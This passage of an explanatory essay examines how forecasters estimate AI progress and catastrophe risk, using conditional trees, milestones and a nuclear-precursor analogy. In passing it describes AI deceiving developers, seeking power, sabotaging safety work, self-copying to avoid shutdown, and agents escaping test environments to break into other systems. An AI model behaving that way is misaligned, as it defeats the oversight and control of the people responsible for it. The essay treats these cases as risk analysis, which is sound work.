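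In the first three rounds, the public expected less AI progress than the experts on 71% of the questions where the two could be compared. Computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts as one another. Experts differed widely as individuals, however. Asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter 30% or less. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a prize of $1 million.)

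One early result shows that such forecasts are easy to misreport. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would pick each one as the closest to reality in December 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is sure that a party will win 23% of the vote doesn't think it has a 23% chance of winning the election. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

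### Who underestimated AI

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

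| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (panel medians) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
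| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last miss was the largest, as Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the LEAP panel's first rounds, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

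A tally made in October is bound to look somewhat one-sided, because a forecast for the end of 2026 could have proved too low by then but not too high. Likewise, a forecast that something will happen in 2054 can be proved too late decades beforehand, while a forecast of 2030 can't be proved too early until 2030. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment so far. These points weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it, since by the end of 2025 the FrontierMath score had already passed what most of the panel expected for the end of 2026.

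The groups' ranking has also begun to change. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the median expert and nine years before the public. Panellists also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters thus seem to have learned from being too cautious.

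People who worry about AI catastrophe have done well on some near-term questions. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about society. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

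The survey is weak evidence that worried people understand AI better. It had no comparison group of unworried forecasters, and respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A catastrophe would also depend on how companies, governments and the public respond to AI, and the respondents misjudged the public's concern by a factor of three.

### From one kind of question to another

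Forecasting skill may not carry over even between fairly similar kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI progress an anomaly, because techniques that work well in other fields have led top forecasters to underestimate it every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI forecasting systems, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, made the same mistake. Some experts told Alexander that they saw no anomaly.

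About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as "If the Democrats win the next election, how likely is a stock market crash?", than on ordinary ones. Experts expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, and thought they were still worse at it than top superforecasters.

The institute's researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then score forecasts of what a decision would cause, which is impossible with real history. Success in the game would not show whether the skill extends to the real world.

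The most important part of a catastrophe forecast is also a conditional probability, the chance of disaster if people build powerful AI. Near-term questions about benchmarks and revenue don't cover it.

### Arrival and danger

An estimate of catastrophe can be split into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by a given date) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI).

We can call the formula's two terms arrival and danger. The formula leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI or by AI that comes after the date. Evidence of fast progress, such as METR's report on Anthropic, is mainly relevant to arrival.

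Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The median AI expert gave 20%. Asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and AI experts put it at 6%. Multiplying each group's two figures gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humans are extinct by 2100, which is 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for AI experts.

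| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe estimate if danger is 1% (superforecasters) | Catastrophe estimate if danger is 6% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.13% | 0.78% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 1.20% |
| 26% | 0.26% | 1.56% |
| 40% | 0.40% | 2.40% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 6.00% |

The experts' product is about nine times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of arrival was 1.5 times as high and their estimate of danger six times as high, so the two groups disagreed mainly about danger. Because superforecasters put danger at 1%, their product would have been only 1% even if they had been certain of AGI by 2070, which is still below the experts' 1.2%.

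These figures are rough, because multiplying medians is inexact and the question about danger didn't require AI to be the cause. The same people's direct estimates of extinction from AI were somewhat higher, at 0.225% and 2%. Estimates of when AI will arrive also depend heavily on how it is defined. The superforecasters who gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. Some answers were inconsistent. The median AI expert gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so by 2100.

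Superforecasters now seem to think AGI is much more likely to arrive. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median date if they do. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, three times the 13% by 2070 in the earlier survey, although the people and the definition differ. If their estimate of danger were still 1%, the product would be 0.4%.

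How much a sceptic should change their estimate depends on their reasons for it. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many others saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Anyone whose estimate was low for that reason should raise it substantially. But a high score on FrontierMath does little to weaken perhaps the most common argument against extinction, which was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard because millions live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

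### When pace changes the danger

The two factors are partly connected. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, there are 40 more years before 2100 in which it could cause a disaster. Rapid progress may also leave less time to make AI safe.

The LEAP panel's answers show how much this can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

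| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures are the medians of the experts' forecasts. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress adds to the danger by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective safeguards before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

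These experts have in effect stated in advance how they should react to rapid progress. If AI matches the rapid scenario by 2030, someone who gave the median answers should put the risk by 2100 at about 10%, unless other evidence has changed their mind. Observers could check whether they do. But rapid progress would only satisfy the condition attached to the 10%. It wouldn't show that the 10% was correct, and slow progress wouldn't confirm the 2% either.

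Near-term accuracy can also bear on danger less directly, because a person who misjudged AI's progress may have misunderstood AI in general, and this could distort their view of its risks. A reader who thinks one of the two groups in the 2022 tournament is right about danger, with even odds between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, would estimate the risk at 3.5%. If the group that better understands AI progress is also right about danger, the ratio of 2.8 to one from the four AI benchmarks gives the experts a 74% chance of being right and raises the reader's estimate to 4.7%.

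That increase assumes that understanding progress and understanding danger always go together. If the reader thinks this has only a one-in-five chance of being true, and that the benchmarks otherwise reveal nothing about danger, the estimate rises from 3.5% to about 3.7%. The near-zero correlations in the tournament are a reason to keep the adjustment small, although they are based on accuracy across all 38 questions, including those about hydrogen and carbon capture. A better test would compare people's scores on AI questions alone with their estimates of how dangerous powerful AI would be once it exists. The LEAP panel is large enough to try this.

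## Forecasts tied to earlier milestones

The LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses overall. A forecaster can also tie an estimate to a milestone, a narrower event that would make a catastrophe more likely. The forecaster sets a deadline for the milestone, gives it a probability, and says in advance how the estimate of catastrophe will change if the milestone happens and if it doesn't. Critics then have something to check long before the deadline for the catastrophe.

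### The arithmetic of a milestone

Call the catastrophe D and the milestone M. The rules of probability require that

P(D) = P(D|M) × P(M) + P(D|not M) × P(not M),

where P(D|M) is the probability of catastrophe if the milestone happens. The overall estimate is an average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance, gives the milestone a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and says that it would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 25%. These three numbers fix the fourth:

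P(D|not M) = (0.10 − 0.25 × 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 3.6%.

If 2028 ends without the milestone, the forecaster has to lower the estimate to about 3.6%. Anyone who kept the original numbers can show that still saying 10% is inconsistent, unless there has been other bad news strong enough to triple the odds of catastrophe. The estimate should also fall gradually before the deadline. If the milestone was equally likely to happen at any time in that period, the estimate should be about 7.4% if it hasn't happened by halfway through.

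A missed milestone can therefore lower a 10% forecast much more than a few years without a catastrophe, which are only weak evidence against it. But the forecaster decides how much the milestone matters. Someone who says that reaching it would raise the estimate only from 10% to 11% never has to go below 9.6% if it is missed, and so risks little.

Like other tests of consistency, this one can't show that the numbers are accurate. If the milestone happens, the forecaster changes the forecast to 25%, but nobody has tested whether 25% is right.

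### How researchers look for good milestones

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding milestones that would change people's minds. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch point is an event that may or may not happen, and each path ends in a probability of catastrophe. In this study, the catastrophe was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament.

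The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They usually asked for one plausible path towards extinction, with a warning sign at each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, and the interviewee said how much it would change their estimate of the risk. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Its staff then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

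Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters, who thought extinction unlikely, then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried, answered a few questions each. The survey software prompted people to revise their answers if P(D|M) × P(M) was higher than P(D), which is impossible.

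The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer could be expected to change a person's belief. An event that would transform someone's estimate but almost certainly won't happen scores poorly, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. The score uses a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A question's score is the average share of a person's entropy about the catastrophe that its answer would remove. In the example above, entropy starts at 0.469. It rises to 0.811 if the milestone happens and falls to 0.222 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 0.399, so learning whether the milestone happens would remove about 15% of the uncertainty on average.

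Few real questions did as well. The superforecasters' best question scored 6.3% on average, and the experts' best scored 14.7%. The experts' question was whether, in 2070, the world would still lack an AI that was both highly capable and apparently aligned (reliably acting as its developers intend), so the answer may not be known for decades.

The table gives the average answers for five events. The multiplier is the estimated chance of extinction if the event happens, divided by the current estimate.

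| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
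| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | not asked | not asked |
| "Human-machine intelligence parity", by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.4 |

Readers can't apply the formula to these averages. A 16% chance of multiplying the risk by 13.4 would alone contribute more than twice the current estimate, which is impossible if one person's answers are consistent. The average multiplier is so high because of one superforecaster, who gave the first event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers are consistent, and they imply that the estimate should fall to 0.05% if 2030 passes without the event. Most of the others said the event would change their estimate little or not at all.

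With so few respondents, no question scored significantly higher than another within either group. But among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events: the restrictions on people's lives, the million deaths, the power-seeking AI, and a finding by experts that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be practical and fairly cheap to make. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94%. That estimate would be about ten times as high if all four events happened and about 0.3 times as high if none did. These sceptics have therefore said what would alarm them and, in effect, that their average should fall to roughly 0.3% if none of the four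 happens by its deadline, the last of which is in 2050.

Their earlier average had been only 0.25%. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, perhaps because of events in the intervening months or because working through the scenarios made the danger seem more likely. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction along with four of the most informative indicators, so a larger group can now create the same kind of record.

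### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

The institute also brought the two camps together to look for milestones that would reduce their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

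The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants said they changed their forecasts because of outside events, such as governments' reactions to GPT-4, rather than the discussion. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants and staff suggested about 250 milestones. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each. The best question for narrowing the gap between opponents' forecasts was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

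A calculation helps explain why the figure is so small. Suppose both sides give a milestone a 30% chance. The worried side would go from 20% to 40% if it happened and to 11.4% if it didn't, while the sceptics would go from 0.1% to 0.3% or to 0.014%. The gap would grow from 19.9 points to 39.7 or shrink to 11.4, and the probability-weighted average of those two gaps is still 19.9. A milestone can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. In the 2022 tournament the most and least worried participants gave similar answers to most short-range questions, so milestones they disagreed about were hard to find.

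The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%. Much of the dispute also concerns dates long after 2030. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI would occur within the next thousand years.

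The 5% is an average over both answers to one question, so it doesn't show that evidence before 2030 is nearly useless. A surprising answer could move people much further, and so could several answers together, though the researchers did not ask about combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find one question that would settle much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

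The most informative questions for the worried participants were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power in harmful ways. Economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which get most of the attention in public debate, did little to change either side's views. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would have changed their minds by 2030.

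### Clusters of questions

A single question may settle little, so forecasters can ask several related ones. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) as a way to combine scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first imagine several plausible futures. For each, they write questions about earlier events that would suggest the world was heading that way, and forecasters give each event a probability. The scenarios help people think of the right questions, and the answers show which scenario deserves more attention.

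The method would supply the rival scenarios that graders of *AI 2027* lacked. A rough set might have three futures: AI automates research and people lose control of it, AI automates research and people keep control, or progress stalls. A reader could start with the probabilities in the second column below, then ask whether AI will greatly speed up research by a certain date and whether researchers will prove by then that an AI sabotaged safety work to protect its own goals.

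| Future | Starting probability | Chance of speed-up | Chance of no proven sabotage | After speed-up | After speed-up and no proven sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, control lost | 20% | 90% | 60% | 31% | 23% |
| Automation, control kept | 40% | 90% | 90% | 62% | 69% |
| Progress stalls | 40% | 10% | 95% | 7% | 8% |

A speed-up nearly rules out the stalled future, but the odds of losing control versus keeping it stay at one to two because a speed-up is equally likely in both futures. Only the answer to the sabotage question changes those odds. A cluster with only benchmark and revenue questions, however many, would therefore never show whether people were likely to keep control.

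The calculation treats the two answers as independent within each future. Real answers often have a common cause, as the four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament did, so someone who multiplies ten likelihood ratios may end up far too confident. Choosing the futures also takes judgement, and the list may leave out the one that actually happens.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have given different forecasts for the same milestone. Erdil, one of the three critics behind *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) interviewed them together in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would improve so explosively that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave this a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%.

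Assuming Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5 if such AI arrives in time and 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 if it doesn't. If the two forecasts start at even odds, the chance that Kokotajlo's is the better one rises to 71% in the first case and falls to 38% in the second. Neither result would be decisive. Both men agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that either is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

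In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from late 2023, Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, and Erdil's was 40. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. The two definitions differ, but Erdil's date has apparently moved more than 20 years earlier in three years, while Kokotajlo still expects the decisive change at about the same time. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil acknowledged that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about revenue. He had once thought leading labs might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year within ten years, and by the time of that conversation he expected this in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July 2026.

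They also made predictions for 2027:

| Prediction for 2027 | Who made it | Would it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | Kokotajlo | Yes, strongly if it happens |
| AI research becomes fully automated (slightly more likely than not) | Kokotajlo | Yes |
| AI can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop | Erdil | Hardly |
| AI-controlled robots do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed | Erdil | Hardly |

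Erdil's predictions are easier to picture and would be impressive if they came true, but they are a weak test of whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 presumably expects AI to be good at video games by then. If AI still can't finish some of the games at the end of the year, that would count slightly against Erdil's view and more against Kokotajlo's.

None of these predictions tests the other main disagreement in the interview, over how AIs would treat people once AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them. The two also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo told Patel that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years, but that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge unless companies slow down substantially. If the AI arrives in 2028, that would support his view of how fast AI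 improves, but it wouldn't show what the AI will do next.

### What counts as the milestone

Even this pair of forecasts would be hard to score, because the interview contains two versions of the event. In Patel's summary, AI surpasses every expert before 2029. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance, over the three years to November 2029, of AI that makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months without much more computing power. If AI surpassed the experts in 2028 mainly because companies had built far more data centres, Kokotajlo could claim success and Erdil could reply that the event he doubted had not happened. Using 10% rather than 20% as Erdil's forecast would also raise the ratio for an arrival from 2.5 to 5.

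Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of problem outcome ambiguity. One of their examples is a Metaculus question on whether there will be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. People could disagree about what counts as parity, so the question's rules define it by an exam. A machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, spend two hours answering the same questions, and the machine has to outscore at least two of the students. This is much easier to judge, but an AI could pass such an exam long before it could do a graduate student's job. Two forecasters who agree about AI may therefore give very different probabilities if one answers the headline and the other answers the rules.

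The question was also a poor milestone for sceptics. It was the most popular AI question on Metaculus with a deadline after 2030 when McCaslin and colleagues ran their survey. The superforecasters gave parity a 53% chance but said that reaching it would not change their estimate of the chance of extinction. The experts found the question more informative.

Benchmarks avoid arguments about wording because they produce a score. But a score can stop tracking the ability it is supposed to measure, for instance when developers train their models on similar problems or the answers leak into the training data. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In METR's randomised trial, programmers took longer with AI tools at a time when AIs were doing well on coding tests.

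Suppose the milestone in the original example, which has a 30% chance of being reached, is an ability such as running a laboratory unaided, and forecasters use a benchmark to detect it. An AI with the ability passes 95% of the time, but an AI without it passes 40% of the time. A pass should then raise the estimate of catastrophe from 10% to only 14%, and a fail should lower it to 4.3%. A forecaster who goes straight to 25% after a pass is treating the pass as proof that the AI has the ability.

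Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once the best AIs score close to 100%. In a later note on *AI Timelines*, a participant in the 2023 dialogue recalled funding benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and expecting AIs to master them within two or three years. A milestone for 2035 therefore can't depend on a test written today unless someone keeps replacing the test, and whoever writes the replacement can make the milestone easier or harder to reach. Real-world results, such as a company running for a year without human programmers, stay useful as milestones for longer, but they depend on prices, laws and managers' caution as well as on what AIs can do.

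### Speed, danger and warning signs

Milestones that measure the speed of AI progress are mainly evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive, and much less about how dangerous it will be. They are popular partly because people know how to forecast them. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasters who did well on AI earned their reputations mostly on technical questions, where they could extend straight lines on a graph. According to Nardo, the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on. If so, some of the milestones that matter most to danger, such as whether governments intervene in time, will be the hardest to predict.

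A milestone can be more closely tied to danger if forecasters concentrate on one kind of disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the researchers asked about 2028 and also about the effect of safeguards.

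These experts have said which abilities would worry them, and how much, and a laboratory can test for those abilities without anyone releasing a virus. If the 0.3% was meant to cover every possibility, an expert who gave both figures could give those abilities at most a 20% chance without contradiction, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. An expert who thought the abilities were likely would have needed to give a figure higher than 0.3%. The survey's results don't apply directly to an AI takeover, because epidemics have happened before and biologists understand many of the steps that lead to them.

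The most relevant milestones for a takeover are warning events, in which an AI acts against the people in charge of it. In 2026 AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Worried observers and sceptics can both easily claim afterwards that they expected something like this.

A milestone is harder to dismiss afterward if forecasters have written down in advance how much it would change their estimates. In the institute's survey, the worried experts gave the costly deception incident a 66% chance and said that it would multiply their risk estimates by only 1.1, so they could reasonably change them very little if it happened. The superforecasters thought the incident half as likely and said that it would triple their estimates, so any who then left theirs unchanged would need to explain why.

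People can still avoid updating when a milestone occurs, because they imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AIs are dangerous may picture one holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria. If a harmless case then occurs, the sceptic can consistently decline to update, and the worried person should also update less than planned. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for a separate estimate for each level of severity.

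*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into someone else's tree as another remedy. A sceptic who does this with a worried person's tree may find that the two of them disagree on only one branch, and they can then look for evidence about it.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear safety engineers face a similar problem, because there have been too few meltdowns to estimate the risk by counting them. Instead, they work out which combinations of failures would damage a reactor's core and how likely each combination is. To check the result, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. For example, a plant might lose outside power while a backup generator is out of order.

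Analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. They add up these chances for all the precursors in a period and divide by the reactors' combined years of operation. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have ten precursors, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The total is 0.01 over 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. If engineers had calculated one per million reactor-years from the design, they would know they had probably missed something, even though no core had melted.

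An early use of the method had a similar effect. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, studied American plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a few in 1,000, dozens of times as high. A handful of serious events, including the accident at Three Mile Island, accounted for much of that estimate, which the nuclear industry disputed as too high.

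The same reasoning could make a forecast of AI catastrophe much easier to test. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year if it is steady. If catastrophes develop only from serious incidents, and one incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe, there should be about one serious incident a year. The table shows how long the world would have to go without one before the forecast fell below the 5% threshold.

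| Share of serious incidents that become catastrophes | Incidents expected in ten years | Years without an incident needed to reject the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1 | 284 |
| One in 10 | 1.1 | 28 |
| One in 100 | 10.5 | about 3 |

A forecast can be tested within a few years if the forecaster expects many near misses for every catastrophe, but not if they expect none. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to expecting none, since they think a sufficiently capable AI would hide its aims until it could win. They would not accept a few years without near misses as a refutation, but they would have to say how many failed attempts by less capable AIs they expect first.

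If serious incidents do happen, people will argue about how close each one came to disaster, and the comparison with reactors is weakest on this question. Nuclear engineers know which safety systems were left and have failure rates for pumps, valves and generators from long experience. When an AI agent escapes from a test, nobody has a comparable list of the remaining barriers or knows how likely a more capable agent would be to get past them. The original disagreement could therefore recur over a single incident, with one analyst putting the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 and another at one in a million.

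The count also depends on which incidents get reported. American nuclear plants have to report events of this kind to the regulator, and analysts work from those reports. If AI companies can choose what to disclose, a year with few known incidents may mean either that their systems were safe or that the companies disclosed little.
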